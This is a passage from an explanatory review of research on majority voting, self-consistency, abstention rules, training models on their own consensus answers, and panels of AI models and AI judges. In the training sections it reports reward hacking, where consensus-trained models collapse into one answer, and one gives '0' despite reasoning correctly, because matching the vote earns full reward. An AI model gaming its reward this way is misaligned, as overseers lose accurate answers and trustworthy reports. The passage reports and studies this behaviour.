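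This check relies on the doubtful assumption that attempts based on knowledge will cite the same mechanism, while attempts that share a mistake will each make up their own justification. A misconception can come with a standard justification too. In one of the study's examples, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight attempts gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause and reasoned as if the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. Within the unanimous MedQA questions, the coherence score had an AUROC of only 0.587.

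The other check, which they call a counter-evidence probe, tries to change the model's mind:

1. The system tells the model which answer all the attempts gave, and asks for two to four search queries that might turn up evidence against it.
2. It runs the searches and collects up to eight documents.
3. It asks the model the question eight more times with these documents attached. The instructions say to take the evidence seriously but to keep the answer unless the evidence really warrants a change.
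4. It records the share of attempts that keep the original answer (the keep rate). The consensus has "flipped" if the original answer no longer wins the vote.

In the pneumonia case, the model's queries were about infections caught in hospital, and it switched to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, in all eight new attempts. The important clue had been in the question from the start.

Wrong answers flipped more often than right ones on every question set. With Qwen3-8B, between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Control experiments on MedQA link the difference to the content of the documents. When the researchers gave the sceptical instructions without documents, no answers flipped. Unrelated documents flipped 1.0% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones. The real counter-evidence with neutral instructions flipped 12.0% of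 wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones, close to the results for the full probe.

This is good evidence that the probe responds to something real, but a flip is weak evidence about any one answer. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers flipped, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones, so about two-thirds of the answers that flipped had been right. Among the answers that didn't flip, about 12% were still wrong, only slightly below the 13.4% before the probe. The keep rate does better than a simple flip count because it also uses partial changes, such as three attempts out of eight switching. Combined with the coherence score, it reached an AUROC of 0.685 within the unanimous MedQA questions, where the votes score 0.5 because they are all identical.

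The study's main AUROC of 0.696 covers all MedQA questions, whether or not the answers were unanimous. It comes from a statistical model that combines 34 measurements of how the agreement formed, such as how long a minority answer survived and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. Wang and colleagues compare it with the 0.512 for final agreement. First-round agreement, which requires no extra computation and has an AUROC of 0.677, is a fairer comparison.

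### A rule for when to abstain

The same study uses the scores for unanimous questions to build a rule for when to abstain, with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a hospital will accept errors in at most 15% of the answers it receives. It first needs a set of questions with known answers to choose a cut-off score. It tests twenty cut-offs on this set, from answering only the top-scoring 5% of unanimous questions to answering all of them. For each cut-off, it counts the errors among the answered questions and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 15%.

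A cut-off passes only if that probability is at most 0.125%. The standard is strict because trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The rule uses the passing cut-off that lets the model answer the most questions, and abstains on all of them if none passes. The whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a cut-off whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

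At the 15% limit, the rule answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Without the rule, answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of 13.4%, which is already below the limit. The rule therefore cut the error rate by about a third but withheld nearly half of the unanimous answers.

The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. When the researchers pooled MedQA and MMLU-Pro questions to choose a cut-off, no cut-off passed. Even though the rule met its limit for MedQA as a whole, 19.1% of the answers it accepted in emergency medicine were wrong.

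All three models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the 13.4% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to those. The rate varied even among models of this size. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. Shu measured a low error correlation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that some stronger models repeat their mistakes less, but did not report how often that model's unanimous answers were wrong. The expert-level result is a reason for caution, since stronger models will also face questions near the limit of what they know.

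### Training a model on its own majority answers

Some researchers also use the consensus answer to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a question, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like those with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from an answer key. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote. Their method samples 64 attempts at a question and finds the consensus answer. It then trains the model on 32 of those attempts, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches the consensus and 0 if it doesn't.

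The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly on the test questions, without the answers. Its accuracy in single attempts rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The improvement on MATH-500 was close to the improvement from training the same model on the true answers.

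A model can improve by agreeing with itself partly because training turns the consensus answer into its usual answer. For an idealised version of the method, He and colleagues showed that each round of training multiplies the odds of the consensus answer by a fixed amount. Suppose 40% of attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and each round doubles the odds of the consensus answer. After three rounds, the wrong answer's share is 84% and the correct answer's is 8%. If the starting shares were swapped, the correct answer would reach 84% instead. In both cases the agreement rate more than doubles, although the model has received no new evidence.

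This sharpening therefore makes a model more accurate if it usually favours the right answer. But sharpening each question separately could only make a single attempt as accurate as the original vote. Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model did considerably better than that, so training on some questions must have helped it answer others.

They call their explanation "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, the consensus answer was initially right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten attempts produce "15" three times, "12" once and six other numbers once each. The consensus, 15, is wrong. But the six other numbers still get a reward of 0, as they would with an answer key, so six of the ten rewards are right.

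The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because in this example only the three attempts with the wrong answer are rewarded, and the one correct attempt gets nothing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can then raise the wrong answer's share, making it even more likely to win the next vote. Correctly giving zero reward to scattered errors helps to suppress them, but it doesn't direct the model towards the right answer.

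The models probably also gained by learning to finish their answers properly. A model that often runs past the length limit or never states a final answer can improve a lot without learning any mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that the scores didn't measure mathematical ability alone. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged more than 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and its score on those problems was 71.2%.

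An experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a model on 32 problems selected because its consensus answer was nearly always wrong. The model became fully committed to those wrong answers, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems rose. Better test scores therefore don't show that the votes used in training were right.

### When agreement replaces accuracy

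With longer training on more questions, the improvement reverses. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained on the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the model's reward jumped towards its maximum, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

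A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, because identical answers always match the consensus. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes such a model, trained on science questions. On one question about a sugar solution and another about the top speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave "0" as its final answer. It received the full reward both times because every other attempt also gave 0. Self-consistency would show complete agreement for such a model, but that agreement would carry no information about the question.

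He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. The number of questions mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few questions, the model soon settles on an answer to each, and the rewards then stop changing its answers. With a constant supply of new questions, they suggest, giving the same answer to every question becomes an easier way for the model to agree with itself. This would explain why training did not collapse in Zuo's experiments, which used small test sets.

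A model can get worse at particular questions even when its average score is stable. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through the training of three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were problems that the model could solve at first but got worse at. These figures leave out problems that the model at first solved only sometimes and learned to solve reliably, so they don't show the net effect of training. For Qwen3-4B, for example, just 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems went from unsolved to solved, but its single-attempt score rose from 52.9% to 89.1%.

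The damage was mostly to weaker models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. On the problems where the Llama model ended up worse or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Early in training, the consensus answer to a difficult problem often changes from one step to the next. When it stops changing on the vulnerable problems, the model has usually settled on a wrong answer. Their method reduces rewards while the consensus is unstable, keeps some reward for common minority answers, and often skips problems on which the vote was once contested but has become one-sided. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.5% across four test sets with this method, compared with 42.3% with ordinary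 majority training.

Other repairs are also limited because they rely on the model's own votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the consensus answer only when agreement is strong, which filters out doubtful votes but would let through unanimous errors like those on MedQA. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, address only wrong votes caused by chance in a small sample. They note that when the model itself favours the wrong answer, its votes generally can't reveal the mistake without outside information.

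A little outside information can be enough to tell when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their training problems, about 170, and used the true answers to those problems to see when accuracy peaked. Stopping at that point preserved nearly all of the improvement on every other test they tried. They also got stable training without any true answers by taking the votes from the original model once and never updating them. This prevents the model from changing the answers it is trained on, but every mistake in the original votes remains.

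## Experiments that poll several different models

All the votes in the experiments above came from one model, so its habitual mistakes limited what voting could achieve. Two studies from 2026 tested whether different models can correct one another's mistakes and reached opposite conclusions.

### A poll with no consistent benefit

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled five open models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged in size from Google's Gemma-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. Every question had two possible answers, such as yes and no. The table compares a model's single answers with the majority of its 25 answers, and gives each result as a range across the five models.

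| Question set | Questions | Single answers right | Majority answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training) | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |

Pooling the votes of all five models didn't produce a consistent gain either, and neither did four more elaborate rules. Two of the rules use a confidence score from 0 to 100 that each model gives with its answer. One returns the answer with the highest score, and the other gives more weight to votes with higher scores. A third rule weights each vote by the model's prediction of how popular that answer will be. The fourth, called the surprisingly popular rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

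On BoolQ, single answers were right 72.0% of the time on average across the five models. Majority votes were right 73.6% of the time, confidence-weighted votes 73.8% and surprisingly popular answers 74.0%. With only 100 questions, each model's voting score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the experiment can't show which of these rules is most accurate. It could also easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

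Either kind of rule seems unlikely to help much. A model's stated confidence tracked the popularity of its answer nearly as closely as it tracked whether the answer was right. The models predicted the votes well, but the surprisingly popular rule also needs a minority of better-informed voters. Because 25 attempts by one model all draw on the same knowledge, a minority answer among them is more likely to be a stray guess than a sign of better information.

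On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, always picking the answer that the surprisingly popular rule rejected was right 80% of the time. This is probably because the exam's compilers kept only questions that leading models had failed. For yes/no questions, that leaves the ones on which models favour the wrong answer, so any rule that follows the models will do badly.

The exam is therefore a poor test of voting on ordinary questions, but the low scores are good evidence that different models share errors. The five models in the study came out after the exam, and they scored between 10% and 28% on yes/no questions. They should have scored around 50% or better if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the earlier models.

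Two of the other sets are also weak tests. On Predict-the-Future, single answers were no better than a coin toss, and no way of counting votes can recover knowledge that none of the voters has. The Com2Sense numbers are hard to believe, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was right in 62.5% of single attempts but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of questions. Even if every vote was correct on those questions, the correct answer must have lost the rest by an average of about 15 votes to 10. With margins that narrow, repeating the sampling with a little more randomness should often change the winner. Across the models tested on Com2Sense, the winner changed in only 1.5% of cases, so a scoring error seems more likely. That leaves BoolQ as the fairest of the four tests.

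### Agreement about nothing

Denisov-Blanch's team also tested whether models agree when a question has no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed them to several models, and told each model to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter.

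A shared tendency to choose B therefore can't explain the result. The models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them. This is good evidence that models can agree without sharing any relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions arises in the same way.

For mathematics, the team sampled 200 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME, then examined the problems on which a model's consensus answer was wrong. The most common wrong answer made up 65–87% of all wrong answers on MATH, depending on the model, and 20–63% on AIME. These figures exaggerate how concentrated errors usually are, because when wrong answers scatter, the correct answer tends to win the vote and the problem is excluded from the sample. Different models also converged on the same wrong answer on 53% of the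 MATH problems that several of them got wrong.

In the experiments described earlier, majority voting raised accuracy just by counting answers, without a verifier. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because verifiers can filter out the wrong answers, but being able to check answers doesn't affect a vote if nobody checks them.

### A poll that beat repeated attempts

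Liu reached the opposite conclusion with a different design. Liu had Qwen3-235B attempt each problem 12 times, then compared self-consistency with a panel method for choosing among the answers. In the panel method, three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each attempt the problem once, without seeing the 12 attempts or one another's work. The method then returns the candidate answer that most of them reached, and breaks ties in favour of the answer that Qwen gave more often.

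| Question set | Problems | Self-consistency | Panel | Coverage of the 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
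| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from six problems. The panel found a correct answer whenever the 12 attempts included one, so it can't have lost any problem that self-consistency got right. Liu's resampling test gives a 0.1% chance of such a result, but six wins and no losses would happen by luck one time in 64, or 1.6%. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but more reliable, because the panel solved about 49 more of the 674 problems. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the 12 attempts instead, the panel gained 4.8 points on OlympiadBench and again 20 points on AIME 2024.

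Liu's scores are strangely low for these models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85% by itself on a sample of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, while Liu's panel, which includes that model, scored 46%. According to Liu's appendix, the 12 attempts used a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.8, and for single answers the models chose the most likely word at each step. The appendix doesn't give a length limit or indicate whether the models reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-235B can answer with or without long reasoning, and its 36.7% on AIME 2024 looks like a score without it.

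Grading may also have lowered the scores. Liu describes GPQA as a test graded by option letter, but the appendix shows free-text answers. In one example, the grader rejected "1, 2, and 4" because the key had "1, 2, 4". Such problems affect both self-consistency and the panel, so they don't explain why the panel did better. But the gains might be smaller for models running at full strength, which have less room for improvement.

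### Different models or just better ones?

The panel could also have won because its other members were better than Qwen at these problems. When all four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their consensus was right on 70% of problems. Removing either Claude or Kimi lowered this to 50%, while removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

Liu ran a fairer comparison to separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of using stronger ones. It compared a panel of different models with repeated attempts by each of the same models, averaged across those models, so that the typical voter was equally accurate on both sides. Mixing the models added between 12.5 and 16.7 points on AIME 2024, depending on the number of votes. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so the controlled evidence for a large benefit comes only from the 30 problems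 in AIME 2024.

The models' errors became less correlated as the panels became more varied. The correlation averaged 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies. By the formula given earlier, even very large panels with these correlations would be equivalent to only about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 independent votes, respectively.

Weighting each member's vote by its measured accuracy changed Liu's results by at most 1.1 points, so counting all votes equally was good enough for these panels.

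The panel's consensus can also replace a model's own votes in training. Liu had a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt school maths problems, kept the attempts that matched the consensus of three other models, and trained the small model on them. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when it trained on its own majority answers and 5.5 points with the true answers. The consensus had no advantage with a 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 8.5 points from the consensus, 9.0 from its own majority answers and 10.5 from the true answers. Liu ran each version only once, so small differences may be chance.

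### When the whole panel agrees

Liu's formula for panels predicted consensus accuracy with an average error of 2.8 percentage points across the seven question sets. The version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted the rate of unanimous wrong answers with an average error of 0.9 points. Liu measured the formula's inputs on the same questions, so the close fit is less impressive than an accurate forecast would be. But the error for consensus accuracy was about the same (2.4 points) when Liu took the pattern of wrong answers for each set from the other six. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where the formula predicted 53% accuracy and the panel scored 43%.

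For a user, the more important question is how far to trust a unanimous panel. These are the results when the four models answered directly:

| Question set | Consensus answers right | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
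| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Unanimous answers were right more often than the rest on every set, so agreement was some evidence of correctness, though its strength depended on the subject and the format. The AIME figure is perfect but covers only 16 answers. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 3.0% (six questions) on GPQA.

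Liu examined those six. In two of them, the models were right and the grader had wrongly marked their answer as incorrect. The other four involved shared conventions or assumptions. For example, in a question about a particle accelerator, all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key gave 3,536. The two numbers differ by a factor of √2, so a single assumption about the accelerating voltage may explain the difference. The panel was also unanimously wrong on 4.0% of OlympiadBench maths problems.

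When a panel is more accurate, its agreement rate isn't necessarily better at showing which answers are wrong. In the matched comparison on AIME 2024, the agreement rate of the mixed panels had an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than that of repeated attempts by one model.

### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is the form of the answers. Yes/no questions are convenient for comparing rules, but they are the least favourable setting for a plain count, because every model that errs gives the same answer. The correct answer then needs a majority to win, whereas on an open question with scattered errors it can win with less. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, describe yes/no questions as the most favourable setting for polling.

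The two studies also had different goals. Denisov-Blanch's team looked for a voting rule that beats a single answer on every kind of question, while Liu tested whether other models are better at selecting among answers than the model that wrote them. Their findings on repeated attempts by one model are compatible. In Liu's experiments, self-consistency stopped improving after about eight attempts, and it reached only 43.3% on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts.

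Scattered errors can't fully explain Liu's results, though. The most common wrong answer accounted for 78% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and 94% on GSM8K, but only 49% on GPQA. Easy sets inflate this measure, because when only one of the four models misses a problem, its answer is automatically the most common wrong one. Still, the panel seems to have done well on the easier maths mainly because its models seldom missed the same problem. Scattered errors matter more on problems like AIME's, where a correct answer often has to win without a majority.

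### How often models share a wrong answer

In a much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

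Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Exam writers often include an option that matches a common mistake, and human candidates converge on it too. The comparison with random choice therefore doesn't prove that the models are unusually alike. But the reason models share a wrong answer makes little difference to someone counting their votes.

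Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. But two models on HELM with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so polling both would in effect be polling one model twice.

More accurate models also shared more errors. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM data, two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models from different companies. On the Hugging Face data, the difference is about 5 percentage points.

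Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They took how often two models choose the same option and subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They then divided the difference by its largest possible value, so a score of 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement.

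For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as strongly agreeing or disagreeing.

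The team divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups gave more similar answers. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Another possible cause is mistakes in the answer keys. A very accurate model makes few real errors, so questions with wrong keys make up more of its apparent errors. On those questions, good models should agree with one another and not with the key.

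Evidence from 2026 on newer models is less direct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in probability forecasts for 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 70% chance make the same error if it doesn't happen.

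Strong models still differ enough for combining them to help. When Liu replaced the panel with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the new panel beat self-consistency on OlympiadBench by 8.3 points, slightly more than the original panel did. The experiment didn't measure whether models' errors grow more alike as the models improve. Kim's and Goel's teams found that trend in older models, and their results remain the best evidence on the question.

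### The best member can beat the vote

A panel of models can share many errors and still do better than its typical member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

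The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models. The models averaged 74.6%, so the vote was almost ten points better than picking one at random. Manrique's team concludes that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for anyone who already knew to use Gemini.

The team also reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but gives no chance level to compare this with. If the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. The models probably did share misconceptions, but the figure exaggerates how many.

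Some of the shared failures came from flawed questions. All 15 models missed the same five questions, including one that asked about an official resolution without supplying its text. Another question, which 14 models missed, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A better voting method or a better set of models would not fix such questions.

Unlike voting, choosing the best model requires questions with known answers. In this experiment, though, the 305 questions were enough to show, by a standard statistical test, that Gemini was more accurate than each of the other 14 models. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel, and recommends voting when nobody knows which member is strongest. Someone who has a few hundred questions with known answers from the same field can often find out.

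### What makes a poll more likely to help

The clearest evidence on unequal panels comes from Chen, who formed all 455 possible three-member panels from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was ten points less accurate than the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro, and two points less accurate on an easier mix of questions. Two weaker models that make the same mistake can outvote a stronger one, as in the three-voter example in the theory section.

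The result changed when the models were similar in strength. Chen took six models that were each right between 74% and 87% of the time and compared votes among three different models with votes among three attempts by the best one. The mixed panels were 2.7 points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Mixing models of similar strength can therefore improve accuracy modestly.

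The best choice of models for a panel depends on both their accuracy and how correlated their errors are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models make the best panel if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, another strong model from the same family may add little, and a weaker one from a different family may add more.

Chen gave the same 79 GPQA questions to a large set of models twice, with and without the answer options. The number of questions that every model got wrong was zero with the options and ten without them. Among dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter, even if only by luck, but a model is unlikely to guess the right number or molecule. Open questions therefore lower coverage, but they also make luck a less likely explanation when models agree.

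Large panels fail together more often than you would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. All 67 models in Chen's largest test missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together, so the only way to learn this rate is to test the panel on questions with known answers.

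Models' answers can be averaged when they are estimates. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of their estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled. Making one model's answers more random gave no significant benefit, and neither did weighting estimates by the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

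Choosing panel members for diversity also seems to improve ordinary votes slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels selected for diversity with equally capable panels on ten question sets. The diverse panels returned fewer wrong majority answers on all ten sets and more correct ones on nine. On MMLU-Pro, each improvement was just under one question in a hundred.

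The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where for every hundred questions the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. Their extra disagreement mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions, which is useful if someone can check the unanswered questions.

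## Experiments with panels of AI judges

In the polls described so far, each model worked out its own answer. Judges instead assess an existing answer, which can be easier than solving the problem. For example, someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,633 can still check that it equals 89 times 97.

Judges are more exposed to a common influence than solvers are, because they all read the same text. Ten models solving a physics problem separately may make different mistakes, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours or dropping a minus sign, and so reach different wrong answers. But when ten models judge a solution that omits the conversion, they all read the same mistake in the same confident prose. They usually have only two verdicts to choose from, so the judges who miss the mistake all cast the same vote.

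AI judges can also share habits and tastes. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), almost all the models that reviewed research papers drew more than half of their criticisms from appendix material, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers in earlier years. According to *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Adding reviewers with the same tastes wouldn't correct for that.

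### The original case for panels

In 2024, most evaluations that used an AI judge relied on one large model, such as GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead, in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Across six datasets, their panel did better than a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. It was also less biased towards particular models' answers, possibly because each judge favours its own family and these preferences partly cancel.

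Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, points out that the panel was compared with the average individual judge rather than the best one. On the Colombian law questions, whether voting seemed to help depended on that choice.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had already labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the model chooses the better of two replies, and the correct answers are fixed.

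Only RewardBench involves judging a written answer. On the other three sets, the "judges" are really solving short multiple-choice questions.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
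| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

On MNLI, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The first five provided most of it, equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation would raise that figure above 2.6. The correlation was highest on RewardBench, which fits the idea that judges who read the same finished text share more errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

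The best judge has an advantage in this comparison because Kohli picked it using the same answers that determined its score. That could easily explain a small lead, but not the 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking all the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

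All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong, but they didn't all choose the same wrong label.

Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have cut the error rate from 28% to 9%, but would have left two-thirds of the items undecided.

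### How the independent benchmark works

The prediction of 94% for MNLI comes from a simulation that keeps each judge's error rates but removes the tendency to err together:

1. Kohli divides the items into three groups according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. Within each group, Kohli calculates how often each judge gives each label when the correct label is, say, "neutral". One judge might choose "neutral" 60% of the time, "contradiction" 30% and "entailment" (meaning that the first sentence implies the second) 10%.
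3. For every item, the simulation draws nine votes at random from these rates, with no vote depending on another.
4. It takes the majority, repeats the draw 10,000 times, and records how often the majority is right.

A real panel is unlikely to reach 94%, because the simulation spreads each judge's errors evenly over hundreds of items with the same label. Some of those items probably mislead almost every model, which limits the majority's accuracy, as in the theory section's example.

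Kohli's three groups account for some of this variation in difficulty but explain only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, while ten groups explain 13.5%. Some of the remaining gap could still come from difficulty, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult.

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published study of 27,842 items, Zinner (2026) adjusted for each item's difficulty separately. Before the adjustment, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. After it, the median correlation between their remaining errors was −0.018. Zinner concludes that shared difficulty explains most joint failures.

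This type of adjustment estimates an item's difficulty from the models' answers, so a misconception shared by every model makes the item look difficult. Zinner's result therefore changes the explanation for shared errors more than what a user should do about them.

### Whether better counting helps

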